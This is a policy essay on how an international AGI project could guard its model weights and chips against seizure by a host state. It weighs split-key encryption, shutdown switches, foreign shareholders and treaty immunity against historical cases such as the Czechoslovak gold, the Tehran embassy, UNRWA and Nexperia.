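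Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons, destroy existing bombs within three months, and keep the Security Council veto. Neither government conceded much. In late December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from going further, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

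Better terms probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials also wanted to keep the bomb, because the United States had too few troops to defend Europe without it. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore call the plan's failure overdetermined. Governments never built the balance of plants that it proposed, so the failure is weak evidence about whether that balance would have deterred a seizure.

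*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* shows how hard it is to move from one country's lead to a balance between countries. Its section on the transition reassured Americans that if the plan broke down midway, the United States would still have its plants and would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". That would have sounded much worse to the Soviet government. An international AI project led by the United States would have the same problem, because large data centres take years to build and most of the leading AI companies are American. Until the foreign sites were ready, the United States would hold most of the machines and have the most to gain from seizing them.

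### The "Intelsat for AGI" design

Forethought proposes nine founding members for its "Intelsat for AGI". Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because of their part in making chips.

Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in the other founding states. If the other eight shared their half equally, each would have about 6% of the total. The Dutch or Canadian government would gain very little by seizing the machines on its territory. The American government would get half the total, and could add the chips that American companies use for other things. The lock on the weights and the shutdown switches are meant to offset this American advantage.

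The project would encrypt the weights, give a part to each founder, and allow decryption only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought adds the words "if technically feasible" and does not specify a method. For stored weights there is a well-known one, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The project would encrypt the weights with a short key and split up the key, which is far easier than splitting terabytes. To let any six of nine founders rebuild the key *k*, a computer picks five random numbers and writes the formula

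f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder gets the value of f at a different x, and the key is the value of f at x = 0. Any six values are enough to determine f, but five leave every possible key equally likely. The project could lose three founders' shares and still recover the model, whereas a file simply cut into nine pieces would be useless if one went missing.

Unlocking the weights would take a two-thirds vote, or six of the nine founders, so the United States would need five others to agree, and any four could refuse. No country has a veto, so six of the other eight could unlock the weights over American objections, which Washington might find hard to accept. The Five Eyes together would be one vote short, and the four chip-making countries could block a vote if all four refused.

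It is uncertain whether the other eight founders would resist American pressure. If each had a 30% chance of giving in, independently of the rest, at least five would give in about 6% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, the figure would be 36%. The true figure is probably higher than this calculation suggests, because all eight would face the pressure at once and most of them depend on the United States for their defence.

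Voting follows different rules from the lock.

| Decision | Rule | What the United States needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | More than half of the votes | Nobody, since it has 52% |
| Major decisions, main proposal | Two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders | Five other founders, and about 15 more percentage points of the votes |
| Major decisions, draft treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | About 15 more percentage points |
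| Unlocking the weights | Six of the nine founders | Five other founders |

The other eight founders together have 15%, so the United States would just reach two-thirds, at 67%, if all eight voted with it. If one refused, the United States would need votes from countries that joined later, unless companies had bought many of the remaining shares, which carry no votes when privately owned.

Forethought attaches a plain-English draft treaty to its proposal, but the draft is weaker than the proposal. It does not require the founders' consent to major decisions, and it omits both the lock and the switches. Two-thirds of the votes could amend the treaty, so if companies bought all the shares open to them, the United States could pass an amendment alone. These are probably oversights in what Forethought describes as work in progress. A founder who cared about the lock would want it written into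 the treaty, with a rule like CERN's that every member must consent to a change.

The draft's list of major decisions also leaves out who guards the data centres, who repairs the machines and how the project stores its keys. The United States could presumably decide all of these with its 52%, and together they might matter more than the formula.

Forethought thinks the United States might agree to this because it would want its partners' money, researchers and chip-making equipment. It also thinks American leaders are more likely to join if they expect AI progress to become explosively fast, because they would then be willing to give up more. But the same expectation would make the finished model worth far more to them than their partners' goodwill, so their incentive to break the lock would be strongest in the circumstances most likely to produce the project.

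### What the lock cannot protect

A split key protects a model in storage, but a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. A project trying to build AGI would run its best models all day, so the founders would have to unlock them early, leaving readable copies in American data centres. During training, the weights change constantly, and the software regularly saves complete copies in case of a crash. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns that thieves could take a model that staff were only using internally, and cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. In an American data centre, that help would come from the US government, which the split key is meant to keep out.

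Newer chips can decrypt a model inside the processor and keep it encrypted everywhere else. This would help if a state seized a site, but chip makers designed such features mainly against hackers and a cloud company's own staff. Academic researchers have several times defeated similar protections by attaching equipment to a server, and a government that controlled the building could take as long as it liked to do the same. Cryptographers can also compute on data without decrypting it, but the methods are far too slow for frontier models.

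The project could have the chips erase the key every day unless six founders renewed it. A host that seized the site would then have hours instead of months to copy the weights. That could easily be enough time, so the project would also have to limit how fast data can leave the building.

Know-how is harder to divide among states than machines are. The consultants of 1946 attributed the American lead to its plants and to knowledge "obtainable only in the actual practice of making atomic weapons", and their plan would have recruited the Authority's staff from many countries. Forethought instead proposes hiring one or more companies to build the AI, and its examples, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are all American or American-owned. If the United States took over the project, many of the engineers would already be in the country, and they could probably rebuild much of a lost model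 if they had the chips. The partners would still have a legal claim to the model, but they would have fewer people who knew how to make the next one. They could reduce this gap in know-how by requiring the contractor to run part of the training outside the United States, with teams from several founding states.

The host could also pressure the staff, for example by ordering an engineer to copy the weights and say nothing, or by threatening a foreign researcher with prison. The project could require people from three or four countries to approve any large transfer. The host would then have to coerce several people at once, which would be harder to keep secret, but this would do little to stop police who no longer cared about secrecy. The officials who look after each founder's share of the key would need similar protection, because a spy who bribed or hacked six of them would not need to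 enter a data centre.

The lock does not protect the chips either. After a seizure, the American half of the cluster could run any other model, including one from a private American company. A Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could refuse to sell the United States more of them. Forethought mentions such a threat as a way to get the United States to join. But the punishment would take effect slowly, because the chips already installed would work for years. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but would not be a founder, because Forethought hopes to attract China.

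### Shutdown switches and their misuse

The switches are the only safeguard in the design that covers the chips. The leaders of all nine founding states would have access to the switches, but Forethought does not say how these would work or how many leaders would have to agree to use them.

If an off switch works only when it receives an order to stop, the host can easily defeat it by cutting the cable. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a better design, in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres. The data centres run only while enough messages arrive, so a host that cut the cables would shut down its own machines.

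In Bostrom's example, any two-thirds of the countries could halt the data centres. If the eight founders other than the United States held the keys, halting the data centres would take six of them, and the machines would keep running as long as three countries sent their messages. An American government that had seized the site would therefore need the help of only three countries to keep the machines running, but five to unlock the weights. Requiring messages from five countries would make the two safeguards equally strong, and any four countries could then stop the machines.

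Making the switch easier to use also makes it easier to misuse. If one leader could stop everything alone, and each of the nine had a 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake, out of spite or because a hacker had stolen the key, the chance of a needless shutdown would be 17% per year. Requiring four leaders to act together would cut that to roughly one in 50,000 if their reasons were unrelated. Their reasons would often be related, though, because four allies could easily be in the same trade dispute with Washington.

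A needless shutdown could do great harm if hospitals, banks and power companies relied on the project's models by then. European politicians complained in June 2026 that one government could cut them off from Fable, and under this design a few governments acting together could do the same to everyone. The switch could stop only training and research, leaving public services running, but a host that had seized the site would then have working chips. It seems better to let four founders stop everything for a few days, with the halt ending automatically unless six confirmed it. A host might simply wait for the halt to end, so after any armed entry the machines should need fresh approval from six founders to restart.

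The United States would be better placed than any other host to defeat the switch. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Washington could order them to write software that ignores the messages. The founders could insist on inspecting the designs and the software, but they would be looking for a weakness hidden by the people who knew the chips best. The switch also can't stop a host from using weights it has already copied and moved elsewhere, so a careful government would copy them before sending soldiers.

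### Foreign shareholders

Bostrom mainly relies on making the host unwilling to seize the company. His "open global investment" model would leave AI development to one or more ordinary corporations, probably American, and sell their shares as widely as possible. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could buy shares too, up to perhaps 20% per country. Some shares would carry many more votes, and the company could reserve these for citizens of countries that had accepted rules for responsible AI.

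The US government would still regulate the company and could stop it from releasing a dangerous product. But the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could make a seizure harder by keeping some data centres and copies of the weights abroad, and by giving some of its intellectual property to foreign holding companies. Bostrom would add the message-based switches if foreign investors wanted them.

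Rich and powerful people in the host country would own shares, and Bostrom expects them to defend their property. He compares this with multinational companies that partner with prominent local families before building something expensive in a country with weak courts. He also thinks established property law may be more trustworthy than new legal structures invented for AGI. Because that law already exists, the model could start at once, and private investors could provide much of the money. He acknowledges that a formal treaty might be sturdier in some ways, and would add one later if governments could agree on it.

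Bostrom acknowledges the weak points. American defence companies have protected themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories over many electoral districts. An AGI company could lobby too, but it would employ few people, and voters might blame it for the loss of their jobs. Its profits would also be tempting. Bostrom accepts that rival powers would probably keep building their own AI even if they owned shares in the company.

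His argument has a larger gap, because a government can get what it wants from a company without taking any shares. Bostrom himself notes that the US government can make a company put its orders first under the Defense Production Act, and that it can place officials inside a contractor's plants and limit what foreigners may know. When Lutnick cut foreigners off from Fable and Mythos in June 2026, no shareholder lost any shares. Foreign investors in Anthropic would have kept their claim on its profits but lost the use of those models, like other foreigners.

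The government could also pay shareholders the fair price the constitution requires, which would give them much less reason to resist. That would satisfy a pension fund, but not a foreign government that had bought shares to have a say in how the company developed AGI.

### What investors have deterred

Bostrom gives no cases in which shareholders held a government back, and the closest cases are mixed. The British government owned just over half of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company when Iran nationalised it in 1951. Britain organised a boycott that almost stopped Iran's oil exports, and in 1953 the British and American intelligence services helped overthrow the Iranian prime minister. The company, soon renamed British Petroleum, then got 40% of a new consortium to run the oilfields. Iran suffered heavily for the seizure, but having a powerful shareholder did not prevent it. No group of shareholders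 could do that much harm to the United States.

American courts have a better record with American owners. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had no power to seize the mills, which went back to their owners. This supports Bostrom's view that property law is well entrenched. But if an AI company won the same case, the government would have had nearly two months to copy its weights before returning its buildings and chips.

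Foreign owners have done worse when national security was the issue. Although American investment firms owned a substantial part of ByteDance, the Chinese parent of the video app TikTok, Congress passed a law in April 2024 that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it. President Trump put off enforcing the law for a year, and a deal in January 2026 left ByteDance with just under 20% of the American business. The investors may have helped win the delay, but Trump had his own political reasons to keep a popular app running.

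In 2025 the Dutch government, one of the founders in the Intelsat design, similarly took powers over the decisions of Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner. It feared that the owner would move technology and production to China. But Nexperia finished most of its chips at a factory in southern China. Beijing blocked exports from there, European car makers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November, about seven weeks after issuing it. A Dutch court had separately removed the Chinese chief executive, and that ruling stayed in force.

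Foreign ownership was the reason for the intervention in both countries, so a large Chinese stake in an American AGI company might invite the seizure it was supposed to prevent. Smaller stakes spread over many friendly countries would be less provocative. With this arrangement, American politicians might hesitate to seize the company if their own voters' pension funds held most of the remaining shares, though probably not for long in a crisis.

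Nexperia's factory in China influenced the Dutch government more than its owner's shares did, because the Netherlands and its neighbours would need the factory's products within weeks. An AI project could try to gain similar leverage by keeping things the host would soon need, such as spare parts, the next shipment of chips and the engineers who repair the cluster, outside the host country. For this to work, the project's member governments would have to stop deliveries within days, as Beijing did. Acting that quickly would be much harder for eight governments that wanted American protection than for one that didn't.

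## Do host states keep such promises?

Supporters of legal immunity expect host states to keep their promises most of the time, but supporters of national control and of physical safeguards expect a host to break them once the laboratory becomes valuable enough. Both can cite examples. The Universal Postal Union has worked undisturbed in Bern since the 1870s, while Israel is demolishing a former UN compound in East Jerusalem.

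### The host's calculation

A government that thought only of its own advantage would seize a laboratory when

p × G > C

Here G is what the host would gain from a successful seizure, p is the chance of success, and C is what the host would lose through sanctions, reprisals and a damaged reputation. Suppose, for illustration, that G is 100, p is 0.5 and C is 30. The expected gain, pG, is 50, which is more than C, so the host seizes the laboratory. If safeguards such as splitting the weights among several states cut p to 0.1, the expected gain falls to 10 and the host leaves the laboratory alone.

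A legal promise deters a host from seizing a laboratory mainly by increasing what it would lose. A host that requisitions a laboratory under its own law, having promised nothing, might only have to pay the owners and face complaints. If it had signed a treaty, its partners could lawfully retaliate, and other organisations on its territory might consider moving elsewhere. Suppose this raises the host's losses from 10 to 30. The promise then deters the host if it expects to gain between 10 and 30, but not if it expects to gain more.

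| Gain | Chance of success | Expected gain | Cost | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 30 | Seizes the laboratory |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 30 | Keeps its promise |
| 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 30 | Seizes the laboratory |
| 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 60 | Keeps its promise |

The promise weakens as AI grows more valuable because the gain from breaking it can rise much faster than the cost. A country's trade and reputation are worth about the same to it whether the laboratory's models write emails or design weapons. If the cost stays at 30 and the gain reaches 1,000, even a host with a 4% chance of success would be tempted.

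The punishment could also be much harsher, since partners who feared that the host would dominate them might even go to war. But a successful seizure might make the host strong enough to ignore them. If the host is punished only when the seizure fails, it acts when p × G > (1 − p) × C. A host with an even chance of success would then act for any gain above 30, instead of 60. For a host with a 10% chance, the threshold falls only from 300 to 270. The threat of punishment is therefore least likely to stop strong hosts.

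A host state that belongs to the organisation and can already use its models would gain only exclusive control by seizing them, while a host that only rents out the land would gain access as well. Making the host a full member therefore seems sensible, though a host in a race with a rival might still want exclusive control.

Governments don't make calculations like this, and leaders sometimes act out of anger or to please supporters at home. They also choose again every year whether to keep the promise. If a host had a 2% chance of breaking its promise in any one year, the chance of a breach within twenty years would be about 33%, and a leak of model weights can't be undone.

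### Switzerland

About 40 international organisations have offices in Switzerland, and there is no well-known case of Swiss police forcing their way into one. Swiss courts have also upheld these organisations' immunity when a lot of money was involved. After Argentina stopped paying its debts in 2001, two investment funds tried to seize assets that its central bank kept at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. Switzerland's highest court turned them down in 2010 because the BIS has immunity. FIFA, which governs world football, is an ordinary Swiss association without such immunity, and in May 2015 Swiss prosecutors took documents and data from its Zurich head office.

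Switzerland has had little reason to break its promises to the international organisations it hosts. They bring jobs, conferences and prestige, and it would gain almost nothing by raiding most of them. A raid on the postal union, for example, would yield only postal statistics. Switzerland's record with these organisations is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a frontier laboratory.

In 1940, when Germany and its allies almost surrounded Switzerland, the International Labour Organization moved most of its work from Geneva to Montreal. Switzerland had not seized anything, but the organisation could hardly serve its members from Geneva. An AI laboratory that depended on imported chips and foreign staff might have to leave a neutral host for the same reason.

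A promise can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2022 the ICRC found that hackers had broken into servers that a Swiss contractor ran for it and accessed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people. It did not publicly name a culprit. Nothing suggests Switzerland was involved, but its promise did not keep the data safe. Swiss intelligence has also benefited from secret access to other governments' communications. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold weakened cipher machines to governments around the world while the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned it. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the arrangement since 1993. A host that secretly copied a laboratory's weights would suffer none of the losses in the calculation unless it was caught.

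The United States has a more mixed record as host of the UN. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the UN in New York. A federal judge ruled in June 1988 that Congress had not clearly meant to override the UN's headquarters agreement, and the government did not appeal. American courts apply a later statute over an earlier treaty when the two plainly conflict, so a more explicit law would probably have succeeded. In November 1988 the State Department refused a visa to the organisation's leader, Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva.

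### The Czechoslovak gold

The BIS, which central banks own jointly, has had stronger immunity on paper than almost any other institution. Its 1930 charter protects its property and the deposits it holds from seizure "in time of peace and in time of war". That promise was kept in 1939, but a depositor still lost its gold.

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March. Three days later, under German pressure, the directors of the Czechoslovak national bank ordered the BIS to transfer 23.1 tonnes of gold to an account of the Reichsbank, the German central bank. The gold was in the Bank of England's vaults, so the transfer needed only a change in the books, and the BIS made it within days. The governor of the French central bank wanted to stop it, but the governor of the Bank of England would not join him. The British government told Parliament that the treaties on the BIS's immunity prevented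 it from interfering.

The directors had also ordered the Bank of England to hand over almost 27 tonnes that the Czechoslovak bank held there in its own name. That gold had no special immunity, but it stayed in London because Britain had frozen Czechoslovak assets, while the gold with special immunity went to Germany. After the war an Allied commission shared out the looted gold it had recovered, and Czechoslovakia did not receive most of its share until 1982.

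A better rule for accepting instructions might have saved the gold. In 1940, after the Soviet Union had taken over the Baltic states, their central banks ordered the BIS to send their gold to the Soviet state bank. This time the BIS refused, and it returned the gold to the three countries in 1992, after they regained independence.

An AI laboratory whose members had a right to copies of the weights, or held shares of a key, could face the same problem. An occupying army could force a minister to sign a request that is valid in form. The founding treaty should require the director to refuse instructions from a member that is under occupation or whose government has fallen to a coup, and let the other members decide when to accept them again. It should also let members freeze the laboratory's assets to prevent theft. The BIS's immunity seems to have made such a freeze harder.

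### Embassies

Iranian militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and Iran's leaders soon endorsed the occupation. The militants held 52 Americans for 444 days. In May 1980 the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages and return the building, and Iran ignored it. The United States had by then frozen about $12 billion in Iranian assets, which gave Iran a much stronger reason to settle than the court's order did. Under a January 1981 agreement, the hostages went home, Iran recovered part of the money, and a tribunal in The Hague began to hear claims between the two countries. Iran still holds the embassy, which is now a museum.

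When a crowd broke into the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, staff shredded many of its secret papers. Iranians pieced the strips together by hand and published the documents in dozens of volumes. An AI laboratory would need a much more reliable way to destroy its model weights within minutes.

The gain for Iran's leaders was largely political, since the occupation helped them defeat moderate rivals. Governments have also broken the rule for much smaller gains. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police forced their way into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest Jorge Glas, a former vice-president whom Mexico had just granted asylum. Mexico broke off relations and sued Ecuador at the International Court of Justice, but Glas went to prison. If a government will force its way into an embassy to arrest one politician, a treaty alone seems unlikely to protect a laboratory that the host state considers vital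 to national security.

### Yemen and East Jerusalem

In Yemen, detained UN staff are held by a group that never promised them immunity. The Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran, took the capital, Sanaa, from the recognised government in 2014. In June 2024 they seized 13 UN staff in a wave of raids, and by June 2026 they held 73, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for release of personnel detained by Houthis in Yemen* (2026). The article also reports the UN's position that its Yemeni employees have the same immunity for official acts as its foreign staff. The Houthis say the detainees belonged to an American and Israeli spy network, but The Straits Times' *UN says Yemeni staff member dies in Houthi custody, demands investigation* notes that they have offered no evidence for similar claims about aid organisations.

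The Houthis have released very few of the UN staff they detained. The New Arab's *UN accused of failing to protect Yemeni staff* reports two releases in October 2026, which left 70 current and five former employees in custody that month. Mohammad el Shami, who worked for the UN's human rights office, had already died in custody. He was the second UN employee to die in Houthi detention, and his family learned of his death about a month later, according to Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026). Xinhua's *UN voices concern over seizure of aid facility in Yemen's Mokha* (2026) reports that in September the Houthis also seized a compound that several UN agencies shared in the port of Mokha, after the staff had left.

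The UN has found no remedy. Its deputy spokesman said in November that it had appealed to the Security Council and to countries with influence without getting the results it needed, according to Yeni Safak's *UN condemns broadcast of coerced statement* (2026). The UN can withhold its services, and a spokesperson quoted in Arab News' *Houthi detentions mean aid is 'untenable' in militia-held Yemen, UN says* calls aid work in Houthi areas "untenable" for now. But withholding services hurts hungry Yemenis most, so it puts little pressure on the Houthis.

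An AI laboratory would presumably choose a more stable country. It could still lose its protection if the government that signed the agreement lost control of the site, and it would be easier to take foreign researchers hostage than to seize a data centre.

Israel is a functioning state and has signed the UN's convention on immunities. In October 2024 its parliament banned UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, from operating on what Israel regards as its territory, including East Jerusalem, which Israel annexed and most other governments consider occupied. In October 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel must respect the inviolability of UN premises there. The opinion was not binding, and Israel rejected it. Israeli police entered UNRWA's East Jerusalem headquarters that December, and demolition began in January 2026.

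Israel argues that the agency had already stopped using the site and it had no immunity left. On 1 December 2026 the defence minister, Israel Katz, said his ministry was moving quickly to clear the rest of the site. JNS's *Katz* (2026) lists a military museum, a recruitment office and an office for the minister among the planned replacements.

Israel had meanwhile taken another site, UNRWA's Kalandia training centre. Its forces entered on 25 August 2026, the fifth unauthorised entry since May by the UN's count, and the authorities turned the centre over to the city. *UN threatens to sue Israel over seizure of UNRWA facility in Jerusalem* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Israel says the Jewish National Fund has owned the plot since 1937, while UNRWA says Jordan gave it the use of the site in 1952. Ownership should not decide the matter, because the UN convention protects UN premises whoever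 owns the ground. But a host that owns the land could still use ownership to justify a seizure, so an AI laboratory's agreement should rule out that argument in advance.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned Israel that the dispute could go to the International Court of Justice. The UN can't sue a state there, but when it disagrees with a member about immunities, the convention lets it ask for an advisory opinion, which both sides agree in advance to accept as decisive. This procedure worked when Malaysian companies sued a UN human rights expert over remarks in a magazine. The court advised in 1999 that he was immune, and a Malaysian judge followed the opinion the next year. An AI laboratory's treaty could include the same clause, although the laboratory would need a UN body willing to request the opinion.

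So far, the main consequence for Israel has been criticism. Twelve countries, eight of them EU members, called the August takeover unlawful (Benari 2026, *12 countries condemn Israel over UNRWA center evacuation in Jerusalem*). The UN's member states have not put enough pressure on Israel to change its mind, and many of them have other reasons to stay on good terms with it.

### Honduras and the Próspera zone

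Honduras broke a promise it had made by law. In 2013 it passed a law creating special zones that could set their own rules and taxes and use special courts. Próspera, a private town on the island of Roatán backed by investors linked to the American billionaire Peter Thiel, was founded under that law. A new government had the law repealed in 2022.

The Supreme Court went further in 2024 and declared the zones unconstitutional, along with the constitutional amendments that had allowed them. The judges were unanimous on that, but voted only eight to seven to void the zones from the beginning, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*. That second vote retroactively removed the legal basis for a decade of investment.

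El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reports that the town is still consolidating its hold on its land despite the ruling. The company is claiming about $10.7 billion in arbitration, more than a quarter of Honduras's annual GDP. Honduras left the World Bank's arbitration centre in August 2024, but the cases already under way continued, and a later government rejoined in August 2026. La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi* (2026) counts 14 pending cases against the country. In September the company proposed talks to establish which rules now apply to it and to seek a settlement. The attorney general says he is willing to listen but must enforce the court's ruling.

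The threat of a huge award has probably made Honduras more careful, and it may be part of why Próspera survives. An AI laboratory could use a similar threat to protect its buildings and chips. The threat would do less to protect the weights, because a government that had copied them would still have them after an award several years later.

### Nexperia

The Netherlands had not promised immunity to Nexperia, the Chinese-owned chip maker discussed earlier as an example of leverage. The company's case is a useful guide to what an ordinary company can expect from a rich democracy with independent courts.

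The Dutch government's order of September 2025 barred Nexperia from making significant changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year. A specialist company court in Amsterdam also suspended the Chinese chief executive and put the Nexperia shares held by its owner, Wingtech, under independent management. The government suspended its order that November, but Wingtech did not get the shares back. In February 2026 the court kept its measures in place until the end of an investigation that could last until August 2029, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026).

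Wingtech's sales fell by more than 90% in the first half of 2026, and its auditor could not verify 57% of its assets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Wingtech has sued Nexperia and three executives in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and a court in Dongguan has frozen Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Those subsidiaries had stopped obeying the Dutch headquarters in October 2025.

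The Dutch side has responded with a lawsuit by Nexperia in Amsterdam and a restructuring proposal that would leave Wingtech with the Chinese operations and a minority stake in the rest, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. Wingtech calls this expropriation. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to withdraw certain claims from the Chinese litigation, with penalties of up to €300 million.

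More than a year after the intervention, nobody controls the whole company. The Dutch government may have kept some technology in Europe, but it did not preserve a working supply chain. A host that seized an AI laboratory with a second site abroad could expect a similar split, except that each site might have a complete copy of the model.

The Dutch government could not lawfully have issued its order to an organisation with immunity under a treaty like CERN's, and the Amsterdam court could not have suspended the organisation's director. But a government that really feared losing technology to China might have refused to grant the immunity.

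### Home states and suppliers

The Netherlands has kept its promises to the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. US sanctions have put the court in serious trouble anyway.

The United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court and objects to its investigations of Americans and Israelis. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the court's officials, and the government had sanctioned 17 people by the autumn of 2026. On 9 October it sanctioned the court itself, which the Treasury's sanctions office announced in *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026). Americans and American companies may no longer supply the court with money, goods or services without a licence, and its property in American hands is frozen. The court also loses the use of the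 dollar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate against us".

The Treasury issued four temporary licences at the same time. The broadest, which covers such items as salaries, rent and contributions from member states, expires on 7 April 2027, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. The others cover internet and software services, pensions and people in the court's custody.

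International Criminal Court officials already under US sanctions have lost access to services that American companies provide in Europe. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost lost credit cards issued in Canada and the Netherlands. Her French colleague Nicolas Guillou can't use any Visa or Mastercard. The prosecutor, Karim Khan, reported losing his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft denies cutting him off. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) adds that the court has replaced Microsoft's office software with a German product and at one point paid salaries months in advance.

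The Netherlands has been loyal to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which it hosts, but has limited power to protect it. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, wants to reverse the US sanctions and prevent new ones (Darroch, 2026, *Berendsen says Netherlands will fight US sanctions against ICC*). American visa restrictions and sanctions forced a meeting of the court's member states to move from New York to The Hague (Libnanews, 2026, *CPI*). Three judges are suing the US government (MLex, *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

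The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. Berendsen has called it the "nuclear option". In early December the European commissioner for justice, Michael McGrath, would not say whether the EU would use it to protect the court, though the Commission has published a notice telling European suppliers that they should keep serving the court (News' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026)). When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the statute did not stop large European companies such as the French oil group Total from leaving Iran, because they had more to lose in America.

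An AI laboratory under the same sanctions would be worse off than the court, which can switch to German office software. The laboratory could not easily replace American chips, or the American cloud and maintenance firms that keep them running. The US government could impose these sanctions without entering the host state or breaking any promise to the laboratory.

Export controls give Washington a narrower tool. American rules cover many chips made in other countries because their makers use American designs, software or machines. The rules can also require a licence to move a chip from one country to another. The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied the same kind of power to models. Chips already in the laboratory would keep working for a while, but each repair or expansion could need American approval.

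Moving the machines abroad helps less than it might seem. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) identified 775 existing or planned data centre projects outside the United States. They searched 193 countries and found projects in 123, using news articles, government announcements and industry reports up to the third quarter of 2024. They recorded each project's operator, meaning whoever ran the site or provided cloud services there, and used the announced investment, $360 billion in all, as a rough measure of computing power.

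American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment, and 56% of the investment in projects described as involving AI. Domestic companies operated only 11% of the total. American companies had some role, such as supplying hardware or money, in 93% of the AI investment, and every AI project that named its chips used American designs. Since an estimated 54% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States, Richardson and colleagues calculate that American law could reach about 76% of it:

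0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The true figure could be quite different. About 36% of the investment has no identified operator, and if American companies operated all of it, the figure would be about 93%. But China publishes little about its data centres, and counting them properly would lower the figure. The data also ends before the very large projects that governments and companies announced in 2025 and 2026.

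Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from control. A claim gives control only if the company cooperates and the host state allows it. If an American company were ordered to shut down a data centre in an inviolable laboratory in Geneva, Swiss law or the laboratory's own guards might prevent it from doing so. The company could still withdraw its engineers and stop its software updates, so a laboratory that wanted to be independent would have to operate its own machines.

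The founding treaty could close part of this gap by having all members promise not to sanction the laboratory, block its supplies or use their companies against it. The United States' promise would matter most, but the country would make the same calculation as any host about whether to keep it. It might break this promise more readily than a promise not to seize a site, because it could present a licence refusal as routine regulation.

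Suppliers' power can also protect the laboratory. A small host that seized it would probably lose access to new chips, which is a strong reason not to do so. The United States does not face the same deterrent, because no foreign chip designer is as important. A laboratory in Switzerland would therefore be fairly safe from the Swiss government but exposed to Washington, while one in Texas would be exposed to Washington as both host and supplier.

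### The limits of the record

These cases are a misleading guide to how often hosts break their word. A raid on an embassy gets far more press than sixty quiet years at a patent office, so broken promises are easier to find than kept ones. In the other direction, organisations choose hosts they trust, which makes Switzerland's record look better. Secret theft is almost entirely missing. The cases also mix different kinds of promise, from a treaty with the UN to a Honduran statute, and several took place during a war or revolution.

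More seriously, none of these sites held anything like a frontier AI model. The Reichsbank could spend the Czechoslovak gold only once, whereas a state could use a seized model repeatedly. The largest comparable prize is Russia's foreign reserves, of which Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels, held roughly €190 billion after the invasion of Ukraine. International law strongly protects a foreign central bank's money from seizure. European governments froze the money in 2022 but did not take it. In December 2025 EU leaders decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of basing a loan on the frozen money, largely because Belgium feared lawsuits and Russian reprisals. That is encouraging for immunity, since these fears helped prevent a very large seizure. But freezing the money was itself a serious interference, and Belgium did not think its survival depended on having the money.

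Researchers could start by listing every host agreement since 1945 and recording each forced entry, seizure or expulsion, along with the value of what the host could take. If Switzerland had hosted organisations for a combined 2,000 years and a search found no forced entry, the yearly risk for each organisation would probably be below 0.15%, by a standard statistical rule for events that have not yet happened. That figure would apply only to organisations like those in the list. An AI laboratory would need to know whether breaches become more common when the host could take something more valuable, and there may be too few valuable sites to tell.

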